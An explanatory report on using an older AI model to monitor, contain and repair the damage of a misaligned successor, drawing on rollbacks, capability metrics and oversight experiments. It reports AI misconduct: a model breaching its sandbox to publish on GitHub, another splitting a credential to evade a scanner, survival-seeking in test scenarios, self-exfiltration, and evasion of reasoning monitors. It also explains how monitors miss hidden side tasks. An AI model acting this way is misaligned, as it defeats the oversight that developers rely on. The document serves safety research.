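# Can an earlier, weaker AI model correct a misaligned successor?

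## What is a reverted predecessor, and what would it be asked to do?

A reverted predecessor is an earlier version of an AI model that its developer brings back into use after finding that the newer version, the successor, is misaligned. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend and would reject. Returning to the older model is called a rollback. A developer has good reasons to try one, because it already has the older model, knows from experience how that model behaves, and may be able to make the switch in a day or so. But a rollback only determines which model does the work from then on. It does not stop the successor if it is still running somewhere, delete copies that other people hold, or remove code the successor wrote that is still in use. The open question is whether the predecessor, normally the weaker of the two, could monitor the successor, contain it, or repair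 what it changed.

### Why old versions exist at all

A language model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts slightly at each of several hundred thousand steps. A checkpoint is a copy saved at some point during training. It usually includes more than the weights, so that training can resume where it stopped. *LLMTailor* (2026), a paper on making checkpoints more efficient, also lists the settings of the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and other metadata. Someone who only wants to run the old model doesn't need these extras.

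Developers usually save checkpoints because large training runs often fail. Training Meta's Llama 3 405B took 54 days on about 16,000 graphics processors, with a failure every 2.8 hours, according to figures cited in *DataStates-LLM* (2026). The developers of the trillion-parameter model Ling-1T saved a checkpoint every 48 minutes. They explain in *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) that saving more often reduces the work lost to a failure but takes more time.

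Checkpoints also let developers undo training that has gone wrong. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, records this in unusual detail. The team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, "to make potential rollbacks convenient". While it trained its largest model, an automatic monitor checked the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, every half hour. When the loss stayed too high for ten steps in a row and jumped far enough, the monitor returned the run to a checkpoint saved before the problem began. Over about 450,000 steps of pre-training, the largest model went back by more than one checkpoint interval 40 times, once by 4,217 steps.

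Once a model has been at work outside the laboratory, rolling it back restores its earlier weights and nothing else. The word "rollback" suggests a more complete reversal, like the one possible during a training run, when the team discards the bad stretch and nothing from it enters the finished model.

The K2 record shows two further limits. The monitor tracked only the training loss, and a model with bad aims may predict text as well as any other, so this system would not revert a run because of misalignment. The team also deleted older checkpoints during training, usually keeping one for every 5,000 steps. For the largest model, that is one per 168 billion tokens of training text (a token is a word or a piece of one). A developer who finds a fault late can revert only to a checkpoint it kept. Disk space is a poor reason to keep so few, since the largest model's finished weights take up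 758 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

Some developers keep finished models as a matter of policy. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to preserve the weights of every model it has released, and of every model it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include users' attachment to particular models, research on past models, and the possibility that models have interests of their own. It does not list correcting a bad successor, though the policy would help with that. As worded, the promise does not cover checkpoints made during training. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, a plan for catching and fixing misalignment, suggests a separate use for checkpoints, which is to run the same tests on several of them to help find the cause of a fault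 before rewinding part of the training and trying again.

### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company knew it had a problem. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late Sunday night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to soften the behaviour. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

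The fault came from training, where OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update did well on the usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway.

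This misalignment was mild, and reverting to the earlier model stopped it largely because of the circumstances. GPT-4o acted only when somebody wrote to it, and neither of OpenAI's posts describes any attempt by the model to stay in service. OpenAI controlled the weights, so replacing the model in its own service replaced it for every user. The model had mostly produced conversation, so engineers had no tampered systems to find afterwards.

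However, in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), the New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that the version OpenAI restored had the same fault. They identify it as a release from late March and count it among the updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called too sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine of them went to hospital and three died. The reporters do not sort these cases by model version, so we cannot tell how many involved the withdrawn update, but the rollback could not undo any harm that update had already done.

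### When going back is not enough

Take away any one of the conditions that made the GPT-4o case easy and the developer has work left over after the rollback.

The successor may still be running after the developer reverts to the old model, because sending new requests to the old model does not end tasks the successor has already started. Such tasks have grown long. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes models that act on their own for hours, days or even weeks. Switching the successor off is usually the right response, but it fails if the developer does not know about every running session, cannot stop one halfway without doing damage, or faces a model that acts to prevent the shutdown. There is some laboratory evidence that a model might do this. Anthropic reports that in fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred ethical ways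 of arguing for its own survival, but turned to misaligned behaviour when the scenario left it no other option.

Copies of the successor may exist out of the developer's reach, as is normal for models whose weights are public. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) uses the GPT-4o episode to show what the developer of a closed model can do, and contrasts this with open weights, which spread quickly and irreversibly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds no way to roll back all the copies of a model once its weights are public. A closed model would first have to get out, through theft, a leak or its own actions. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, lists self-exfiltration (a model copying its own weights elsewhere) among the behaviours researchers have seen in controlled experiments, under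 specific circumstances.

Or the successor may have left effects behind. OpenAI's account of its long-running model includes a small, harmless example. Staff had the model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to the company's Slack. The contest's instructions ask for a submission on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then submitted its method on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already read it, and six successive record entries cite it, one of them produced by a rival company's model. OpenAI later paused the model because of incidents like this one, but the pause had no effect on the six entries. The leaked material was a useful trick for training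 models, but closing the submission would have achieved just as little if it had been a password or a working cyberattack.

### The three jobs

The remaining work has three parts. Monitoring means reading a model's actions or outputs to notice harmful ones. Containment means stopping a running model, or its copies, from acting or spreading further. Clean-up means finding and correcting what a model changed.

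Computer security divides the work in a similar way. In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), the US standards agency NIST splits the response to an attack into detecting it, acting on it and recovering from it. According to NIST, recovery used to take a day or two but now often takes weeks or months. The comparison is loose, because a misaligned successor is software that the victim built and gave access to, but it suggests that recovery may well take the longest of the three.

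They also call for different skills. Suppose a developer has let its newest model maintain the company's own software for nine days when an engineer discovers that the model has rented a server nobody asked for and is running a copy of itself there. The company hands all new work to the predecessor. Twelve of the successor's sessions are in the middle of moving a customer database, and stopping them would corrupt it, so staff let them finish while monitoring them. The company's code also contains 6,000 changes that the successor made.

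To monitor the twelve sessions, the predecessor reads each command and assesses what the series as a whole is meant to achieve. For example, one command might open a file of passwords, and another, forty minutes later, might send a small file to an unfamiliar address. The predecessor has to connect the two, but it does not have to be capable of planning the theft. How much ability this takes depends on how well the successor hides its purpose. In one incident that OpenAI describes, a scanner blocked its model after detecting a login credential. The model then split the credential into two disguised fragments and rejoined them only when the program ran, so the scanner never read the whole credential. But the model had stated in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it was bypassing the scanner, so even a fairly weak model reading the full record could have caught it. A model that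 did not disclose its purpose would be harder to catch.

The copy on the rented server will react to attempts to contain it, so the predecessor has to find every other account the copy controls and get them all closed before the copy moves on. To do this, it needs knowledge of networks, speed, and the ability to predict what a stronger model will do next. It also needs the authority to cancel passwords and cut connections, and the cooperation of the firm that owns the server, which may matter more than the predecessor's intelligence.

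Clean-up allows more time, and the successor can't interfere once it is off. The hard part is finding the sabotage in code written by a better programmer than the predecessor. Suppose three of the 6,000 changes are sabotage, and one of them makes the nightly backup skip one table. The predecessor must find all three and fix them without breaking the thousands of good changes that later work depends on. If it finds only two, one sabotaged change remains and the company wrongly believes it is safe. Restoring everything to its state nine days ago would avoid the search but lose all the good work since, and it would not bring back customer records that the backups had skipped.

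The capability gap that matters is the one on the specific task the predecessor is given. The same predecessor could be nearly as good as its successor at reading logs but very bad at chasing it across a network.

### Why turn to the weaker model?

There are too few people to do all this, and they read too slowly, though they would otherwise be the natural choice. If each of the twelve sessions issues a command every two seconds, that makes 21,600 commands an hour. Someone who needs ten seconds to judge a command gets through 360 an hour, so the company would need sixty people reading without a break to cover just one model. Developers have already handed much of this reading to machines. In August 2026 OpenAI added a monitoring system that runs at every token a model produces, which no human staff could do, and escalates concerns, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit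 pause on model reinforcement learning for safety*.

The company's most capable model would be best for the job, but it is the one under suspicion. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes this dilemma. A developer that cannot trust its best models loses an enormous amount of work it could have done with them, but if it trusts them wrongly, they can sabotage its work in ways it may never notice. An equally strong model from another company might serve instead, but the developer would have to show a competitor's system its logs and security arrangements during a crisis. The developer already has the predecessor and knows how it tends to behave.

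*Singapore Consensus 2026* lists the general version of this arrangement, in which people and "relatively trusted weaker systems" together monitor smarter untrusted ones, as a research frontier. It also says a core gap is that nobody has verified the alignment of the overseeing AI systems. A predecessor can be "relatively trusted" and still have flaws. When OpenAI restored the March version of GPT-4o, it had a month's experience of that model with hundreds of millions of users, and the model still flattered them.

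## How wide is the gap between a model and its successor?

The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored in April 2025 was about a month older than the one it withdrew. How much a month matters depends on how fast models improve and on what the developer asks the older one to do. Researchers commonly measure the gap in three ways, which can give quite different impressions of the same two models. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, are a useful pair for comparing these measures.

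### Elo ratings

Elo ratings come from chess. Every player has a number, and only the difference between two players' numbers matters. The weaker player's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

where the gap is the stronger player's rating minus the weaker player's. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, apply this formula to weak AI models guarding against stronger ones, and note that the 10 and the 400 are simply conventions from chess. With a gap of 400 points the exponent is 1, so p is 1/11, or 9%. A gap of 200 points gives the weaker side 24%, and a gap of 100 gives it 36%. Gaps add up while odds multiply. Two steps of 200 points, each worth odds of about three to one, make one step of 400 points at ten to one.

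For language models, the best-known ratings of this kind come from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models without knowing which is which and vote for the one they prefer. Arena turns the votes into ratings with a statistical model based on the same formula. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, one new batch of votes in 2026 favoured whichever model appeared on the left, as well as models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena adjusted the ratings to correct for both biases.

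An early 2026 copy of the text leaderboard in BestHub's *2026 AI Model Leaderboards* lists Opus 4.5 at 1468 points. By spring, CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena* listed Opus 4.6 at 1502, give or take 6. Both figures are for the versions that reason before answering. The 34-point gap means a voter would prefer the older model about 45 times in 100. Ratings drift as votes come in, so comparing copies from different times gives only an approximate gap, but the two models were evidently close.

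Arena ratings don't show that Opus 4.5 could nearly match Opus 4.6 in a conflict. Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, and if both models answer well, they may choose by tone or layout. Engels and colleagues use the ratings as a stand-in for general ability but call them imperfect, and suspect that they partly reflect what people like. The sycophantic GPT-4o update also did well with the users who tried it. The order of the models also changes with the type of work. On the boards BestHub copied, Opus 4.5 stood just below Google's Gemini 3 Flash for text but led the web-development ranking by a wide margin.

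### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a standard test for AI models, and benchmarks wear out. Old models fail the new ones and new models get nearly everything right on the old ones, so no single benchmark can compare models released years apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, gets round this by combining many benchmarks that overlap in the models they cover. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the approach. Epoch AI's *Methodology* traces the statistics to educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

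score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, meaning how sharply scores rise as models get better. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all three quantities together from the scores. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150. Only differences between models mean anything.

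Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering). Models without this training improved by 6 points a year. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, 17 points more than GPT-5 scored thirteen months earlier, a slightly faster rise than the trend.

Globaia, a site that republishes Epoch's data, gives a higher best score of 174. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records that Epoch switched to a new statistical method on 4 November 2026, so subtracting 167 from 174 would be unreliable. Globaia also lists GPT-4 at 122, while Epoch's earlier table listed it at 126. GPT-4 did not change, so the scale has probably stretched, which may account for some of the rise to 174.

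Epoch's earlier table shows how uneven the steps from one model to the next are, even within Anthropic's Opus line:

| Model | Released | Index | 90% interval | Gain on the previous one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 148.0–152.7 | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 153.3–156.6 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 155.9 | 154.1–157.7 | 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 157.7 | 155.6–159.8 | 1.8 |
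| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 | 3.9 |

The score difference between 4.5 and 4.6 is clearly real, but the difference between 4.6 and 4.7 is smaller than the uncertainty in either score. A later model also isn't always stronger. Claude Fable 5, from a different Anthropic line, came out six weeks before Opus 5 and scored about a point higher.

The index has the same weaknesses as its benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that developers can tune a model to do well on particular tests, and that a specialised model may get a low score despite being very good at its speciality. A high score also doesn't guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, including the two at the top of the index. For a developer planning a rollback, this means the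 successor may be less capable than its score suggests, but the predecessor may also do worse than expected when it has to read through nine days of messy logs.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can do. It times skilled people on a set of tasks and finds the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts this 50% time horizon at 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Opus 4.5. METR later estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6.

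METR's time horizon more than doubled in the same ten weeks in which the older model fell only 34 Arena points behind. The ratio is rough, because METR lowered recent values by up to a fifth in a March 2026 correction. It still fits Epoch's index, on which Opus 4.6 gained 5 points. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of that size corresponded to about one doubling of METR's horizon.

This measure no longer works for the newest models. METR gave Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it evaluated in March 2026, a horizon of "at least 16 hours", and warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A lower bound is little help in measuring the gap between two models. A predecessor with a 12-hour horizon has three quarters of its successor's horizon if the successor's true figure is 16 hours, but a fifth if it is 60 hours.

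Success half the time is also a low bar for an overseer, because it could mean missing half of the successor's misbehavior. METR's tasks are mostly software work with results that a computer can check, whereas an overseer judging a suspicious log has no answer key.

### Multiplying the rate by the age

If models improve at a steady pace, the gap after a rollback is roughly the rate of progress times how much older the last trusted checkpoint is than the successor. The gap does not grow while staff decide what to do, unless someone is still training the successor.

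On Epoch's index the rule is plain multiplication. Horizons grow by doubling, so age determines how many times to halve. METR's January table had horizons doubling every 89 days since 2024, but later estimates by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are close to four months. Taking four months, a predecessor t months older keeps a fraction 2^(−t/4) of its successor's horizon. (When Epoch AI tests whether progress has sped up, it takes the logarithm of the horizon, which turns each doubling into a step of equal size, so the two versions of the rule are really the same.)

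| Age of the last trusted checkpoint | Points behind on Epoch's index | Share of the horizon left | What remains of a 16-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 5 | a half | 8 hours |
| 8 months | 9 | a quarter | 4 hours |
| 12 months | 14 | an eighth | 2 hours |

The two columns are quite consistent. At 14 points a year, the 5 points associated with one doubling take a little over four months.

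The rule gives an average, and a particular rollback may differ from it considerably. Going back ten weeks from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.6 would have meant losing about a point, while going back eight weeks from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8 would have meant losing nearly four. Developers now release models so often that the previous version is rarely old. Arena's changelog shows five of Anthropic's leading models joining the text leaderboard between 6 June and 25 September 2026. If only the newest of them had the fault, the developer would go back a few weeks and lose a few points at most. Large gaps occur when the developer has to skip several versions to reach one it can trust.

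### Why a small general gap can decide one task

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and in May that a newer checkpoint of the model had finished it in 6 of 10. A company can survive an intruder who gets stuck halfway far more easily than one who reaches the end.

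Long chains of steps magnify small differences in reliability. If all 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, a model that got each step right 96.3% of the time would finish about three attempts in ten (0.963³² ≈ 0.3). To finish six in ten, it would need 98.4% per step. The two models would look almost identical on a test of single steps. Real steps are not equally hard, and a capable model can often recover from a mistake, so this only illustrates the effect. With only ten attempts, luck could also account for part of the rise from three to six. Still, AISI reported the two results only a month apart, on checkpoints of one model, so even a predecessor from the same training run might lack a skill that its successor has.

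Tasks also differ in how steeply scores rise with general ability, which the slope in Epoch's formula captures. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, a model needs about 13 more points of general ability to go from an expected score of 20% to one of 80%. On WeirdML, which consists of unusual machine-learning problems, it needs about 35. At the current pace, that takes eleven months for the puzzles and two and a half years for WeirdML. If a successor scores 80% on both and the developer goes back to a model from a year earlier, the general gap is 14 points. By Epoch's formula, the predecessor would score about 57% on WeirdML but only 17% on the puzzles.

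Engels and colleagues describe the same thing in Elo terms. In their model, skill at a particular task stays flat until a system reaches some minimum level of general ability, then rises in a straight line, and levels off when further general ability no longer helps. On the rising part, the gap at the task is the general gap multiplied by the slope. If each general point adds two points at the task, a general gap of 100 becomes a task gap of 200, and the weaker side's chance of winning falls from 36% to 24%. If each general point adds three, the chance falls to 15%.

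Researchers tested this on a counting game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever says "21" wins. Language models wrote programs that played the game against each other. The results broadly followed the predicted shape, with some deviations among the weaker models. The upper plateau appears because the game has a perfect strategy, which is to leave the total on 1, 6, 11 or 16 whenever possible. Once a model has found this strategy, a more capable opponent has no advantage against it.

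The predecessor has its best chance on this plateau. Both models may be about as good as anyone can be at noticing that a session has opened the password file, so the gap there would be close to zero. Working out why the session opened it is probably still on the rising part of the curve. Engels and colleagues then measured these slopes in games of actual oversight and found that the slopes differ a good deal from game to game.

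Recent releases show the same unevenness. Fable 5.2 came out about ten weeks after Fable 5.1, in the autumn of 2026. Scores rose from 56.3% to 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a software-engineering benchmark, and from 27.6% to 64.9% on RoboDojo, which tests control of a simulated two-armed robot, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

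Skill at finding security holes matters more here than skill with robots, because containment and clean-up need similar abilities. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) quotes Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer, on the company's scans of its Firefox browser. He reports that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1, although earlier rounds had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. Grinstead works closely with Anthropic, so he is not neutral. If he is right, a developer that went back one version would lose about half of its model's ability to find such bugs.

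### What would widen the gap

Either factor in the rule can grow. The rate would rise if AI speeds up AI research, and there is some evidence that it already has. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on unusual access to the company's internal data. According to passages from it quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores for Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch index have grown at about 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the speedup, and attributes most of it to AI.

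The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

Much of the speed-up is visible only in models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise a steady pace. Epoch's straight line of 14 points a year is based on released models. But a developer may well discover misalignment in an internal model, and Anthropic finished training three of those between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos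 5.2* that METR tested an early version of one of them, and that it was better at AI research than the version Anthropic later released. A developer that relied on public scores could therefore underestimate how far the earlier model had fallen behind its successor.

The later a fault is discovered, the older the last trustworthy model will be. If a fault enters in spring and is found in autumn, every model trained in between is suspect. Such judgements can be slow. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded in November that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed an early-warning threshold. The threshold concerns automated research, not misalignment, but the delay was nearly four months, about the time a horizon takes to double. Misalignment may be harder to date, because a model that recognises a test can behave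 well in it. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 said they suspected they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

The gap is the rate of progress multiplied by the age of the checkpoint. At 14 points a year, a four-month-old checkpoint is 5 points behind. If progress were 1.9 times as fast and the developer had to go back eight months, the gap would be 18 points. Since the horizon doubles with every 5 points, the predecessor would then have less than a tenth of its successor's horizon.

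## How well can a weaker model monitor a stronger one?

A predecessor with less than a tenth of its successor's time horizon may still be a useful monitor, because it only has to recognise harmful work, not produce it. The most systematic evidence comes from Engels and colleagues, who followed their counting game with four oversight games, in which one model tries to do something undetected and another tries to catch it.

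### Separate ratings for the overseer and the overseen

In each game, one model plays the Guard and oversees another, which plays the Houdini. Engels and colleagues paired every model as Guard with every model as Houdini and recorded how often each side won. They used the win rates to compute separate Guard and Houdini Elo ratings for each model, because a model that is good at spotting deception may be bad at deceiving. The Elo formula gives a Guard's chance of winning based on its Guard rating and its opponent's Houdini rating.

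They next compared each rating with the model's Arena rating, their stand-in for general ability. The three-part curve from the counting game has this formula:

E(g) = E₁ when g ≤ g₁

E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g₁ < g < g₂

E(g) = E₂ when g ≥ g₂

Here g is a model's general ability and E is its rating in one role of one game. Between g₁ and g₂, E rises with slope α = (E₂ − E₁)/(g₂ − g₁), so each additional point of general ability adds α points to the rating. Where the results showed no sign of a plateau, the researchers fitted a straight line.

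The fourteen models ranged from Llama 3.2 3B, with 1103 Arena points, to the early 2025 version of ChatGPT-4o, with 1377, so no pairing differed by more than 274 points. All fourteen are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

### The four games

In the party game Mafia, five villagers (the Guards) try to identify a killer (the Houdini) hiding among them. The killer eliminates a villager each night, and each day the survivors talk for three rounds before voting to eliminate a suspect. More capable models were better at both detection and deception, but they improved more at detection. Engels and colleagues tested only this line-up and warn that several killers, or players of mixed ability, could change the result. The villagers can also question their suspect, which a predecessor reading a log cannot do.

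In Debate, two debaters defend opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a judge then picks the winner. The judge is the Guard and the debaters are the Houdinis. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but the debaters' rating stayed flat regardless of their capability. Two other question sets gave similar results, and on a fourth neither side improved much with capability. Engels and colleagues find this promising because it suggests a specialised overseer could cope with an extremely persuasive system.

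The flat line probably depends on the two debaters being equally strong. Stronger debaters argue better for the true answer as well as the false one, so their gains largely cancel out. After a rollback, the predecessor would have no equally strong model to argue against the successor. The developer could use a second copy of the successor for this, but Engels and colleagues point out that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge, and two copies of one misaligned model seem especially likely to do so.

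In Backdoor Code, the Houdini adds a backdoor to a working program, meaning a hidden fault that makes the program fail on one particular input. The Houdini wins if the altered program still passes its original tests, fails on the chosen input, and gets past the Guard, which inspects the code five times and decides by majority vote. The Guards began with a clear advantage, and even the strongest Houdinis did not win much more than half their games against the weakest Guards. But the Houdinis' rating rose steeply with ability while the Guards' hardly rose, so the advantage shrinks as models improve.

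The slope overstates how much better stronger Houdinis were at evading the Guard. They won more often because more of their backdoors worked, but their working backdoors were no more likely to escape detection. Models in 2026 seldom fail to write working code, so most of the gain from writing working backdoors has presumably already happened. An experiment on early 2025 models cannot show whether newer models have also become better at hiding faults. The Guard's task was also easier than catching a real attack, because the backdoors only had to pass automated tests and were often obvious to people, whereas a real attack can involve many files.

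Wargames simulates an AI's attempt to escape from a fictional AI company. In each of five turns, the AI (the Houdini) and its monitor (the Guard) submit five actions each to a narrator, always Gemini 2.0 Flash. The narrator writes what happens and, at the end, decides whether the AI escaped. Across 50 games per pairing, more capable models had higher ratings as Guards. Houdini ratings were mostly constant across models, although Engels and colleagues describe them as rising slowly in their own summary. They suggest that stronger Houdinis may have failed to win more often because models of all strengths used roughly the same strategies.

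The narrator, Gemini 2.0 Flash, may also have held the Houdinis back, because a plan too clever for it to understand would not have helped them. Its stories were repetitive, and in 12% of the transcripts the AI was trying to manipulate a scientist named Dr Anya Sharma, apparently a character from a chatbot website. Engels and colleagues tried stricter rules to see whether ability would then help the Houdinis more, but this made little difference. They caution that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping.

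In Debate and Wargames, the overseen model gained little from extra ability, but this may be because of how the two games were set up. I would not count on a real successor being held back in the same way.

### Head starts and slopes

A predecessor's chances depend on two quantities from these curves. The head start is the number of points by which the predecessor's Guard rating exceeds the Houdini rating of an equally capable model. The Houdini's slope is the number of points a successor gains at the task for each general point of its lead. Together they give the gap that the predecessor faces:

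task gap = (Houdini's slope × successor's lead) − head start

Suppose the head start is 200 points and the slope is 1. A successor with a lead of 100 is still 100 points behind at the task, and the Elo formula gives the predecessor a 64% chance of winning. A lead of 300 puts the successor 100 points ahead, and the chance falls to 36%. A lead of 600 makes the task gap 400 points and the chance 9%. Other slopes give very different results:

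| Houdini's slope | Lead of 100 | Lead of 300 | Lead of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 57% | 36% |
| 1 | 64% | 36% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 9% | 0.3% |

These slopes are illustrative. A lead of 600 is more than twice the widest gap that Engels and colleagues tested, so the last column depends on the lines staying straight well beyond the data.

There is therefore no single gap at which a monitor fails. The contest is even when the successor's lead equals the head start divided by the slope. With a head start of 200, that happens at 100 points if the slope is 2, at 400 points if it is 0.5, and never if it is 0. Without a head start, any lead puts the predecessor behind unless the slope is 0. For a small step between releases, the choice of task matters far more than the gap. With a head start of 200 and a slope of 1, the 34 Arena points between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6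 would lower the predecessor's chance of winning from 76% to 72%.

The Guard's slope also matters. Engels and colleagues recommend designing oversight so that Guards have a head start and a steep slope while Houdinis have a shallow one. A steep Guard slope helps a developer that keeps upgrading its monitor, but it is a disadvantage after a rollback, because the monitor gets worse while the successor stays the same. If the Guard's slope is 2, a predecessor that is another 100 general points back will be 200 points weaker at the task. An older predecessor would do nearly as well as a newer one in Backdoor Code, where the Guards' line was almost flat, but noticeably worse in Debate and Wargames.

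Whether a 64% chance of catching an attempt is good enough depends on how much harm one success would do. If the successor makes three attempts and the outcomes are independent, the predecessor has a 95% chance of catching at least one, which is enough if one detection leads staff to switch the successor off. But it has only a 26% chance of catching all three, so 64% is a poor rate if a single success would be disastrous.

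### Monitors reading records of work

METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) comes closer than any of the four games to having a monitor read a long record of ordinary work. METR gave AI agents a software task and a secret side task, such as installing a package with a known security hole, and asked them not to alert the monitor. METR told the monitor only about the main task. The monitor read the record of each run and estimated the probability that the agent had been doing something else. METR set each monitor's alarm threshold so that it flagged 5% of innocent runs, because otherwise a monitor could catch every side task by flagging every run.

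Models with longer time horizons were better at catching side tasks and at completing them unnoticed. When monitors could not see the agent's reasoning, the ratio between the agent's horizon and the monitor's seemed to predict how often the agent went undetected. A predecessor a year older than its successor, with about an eighth of its horizon, should therefore miss more side tasks than a more recent one would, but METR's data are too limited to estimate how many more. METR used only six main tasks and nine side tasks, and about six runs determined each threshold, which in the worst cases left the results uncertain by around 50 percentage points.

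Two weaker monitors failed on a run in which the agent downloaded and ran a tool for finding security holes. GPT-4 Turbo put the probability of a side task at zero, and GPT-4o identified the tool but concluded that it could be part of the assigned work. METR found that monitors quite often describe a suspicious action correctly and then fail to flag it. GPT-5 caught nearly every run in which the side task was clear and took many steps, but it tended to miss side tasks that left only a small visible trace, which a person might have missed too.

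Older monitors also had trouble with long records. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not process 23% of its runs because the records were too long, and METR counted each of these as if the monitor had found nothing suspicious. Splitting the record into pieces would let an old model read all of it, but a monitor that sees one piece at a time may not connect an opened password file with a small upload forty minutes later.

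METR's agents weren't trained to hide their actions, and most acted quite suspiciously. A successor that hid its actions more skillfully could evade a monitor more often than these results suggest.

Monitors caught more side tasks when they could read the agent's reasoning. With GPT-5 as the agent, they caught 52% of completed side tasks on average without its reasoning and 80% with it, according to figures that METR corrected in July 2026. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the rate rose only from 72% to 78%, perhaps because METR had summaries of its reasoning and not the full text. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* also found that monitors do better with a model's reasoning than with its actions alone. Giving a predecessor the successor's full reasoning may therefore be an easy way to offset some of the gap between them, as long as the reasoning remains a fair guide to what the successor is doing.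 But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that in adversarial tests it could sometimes evade monitors that read its reasoning.

### When a stronger model's errors look right

METR's monitors had to notice when an agent had strayed from its task. Sometimes a monitor must also judge whether the work itself is correct, and then the successor's ability causes problems even if the successor isn't trying to deceive. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models attempted problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. Each model then checked solutions by all 15 without seeing the correct answers.

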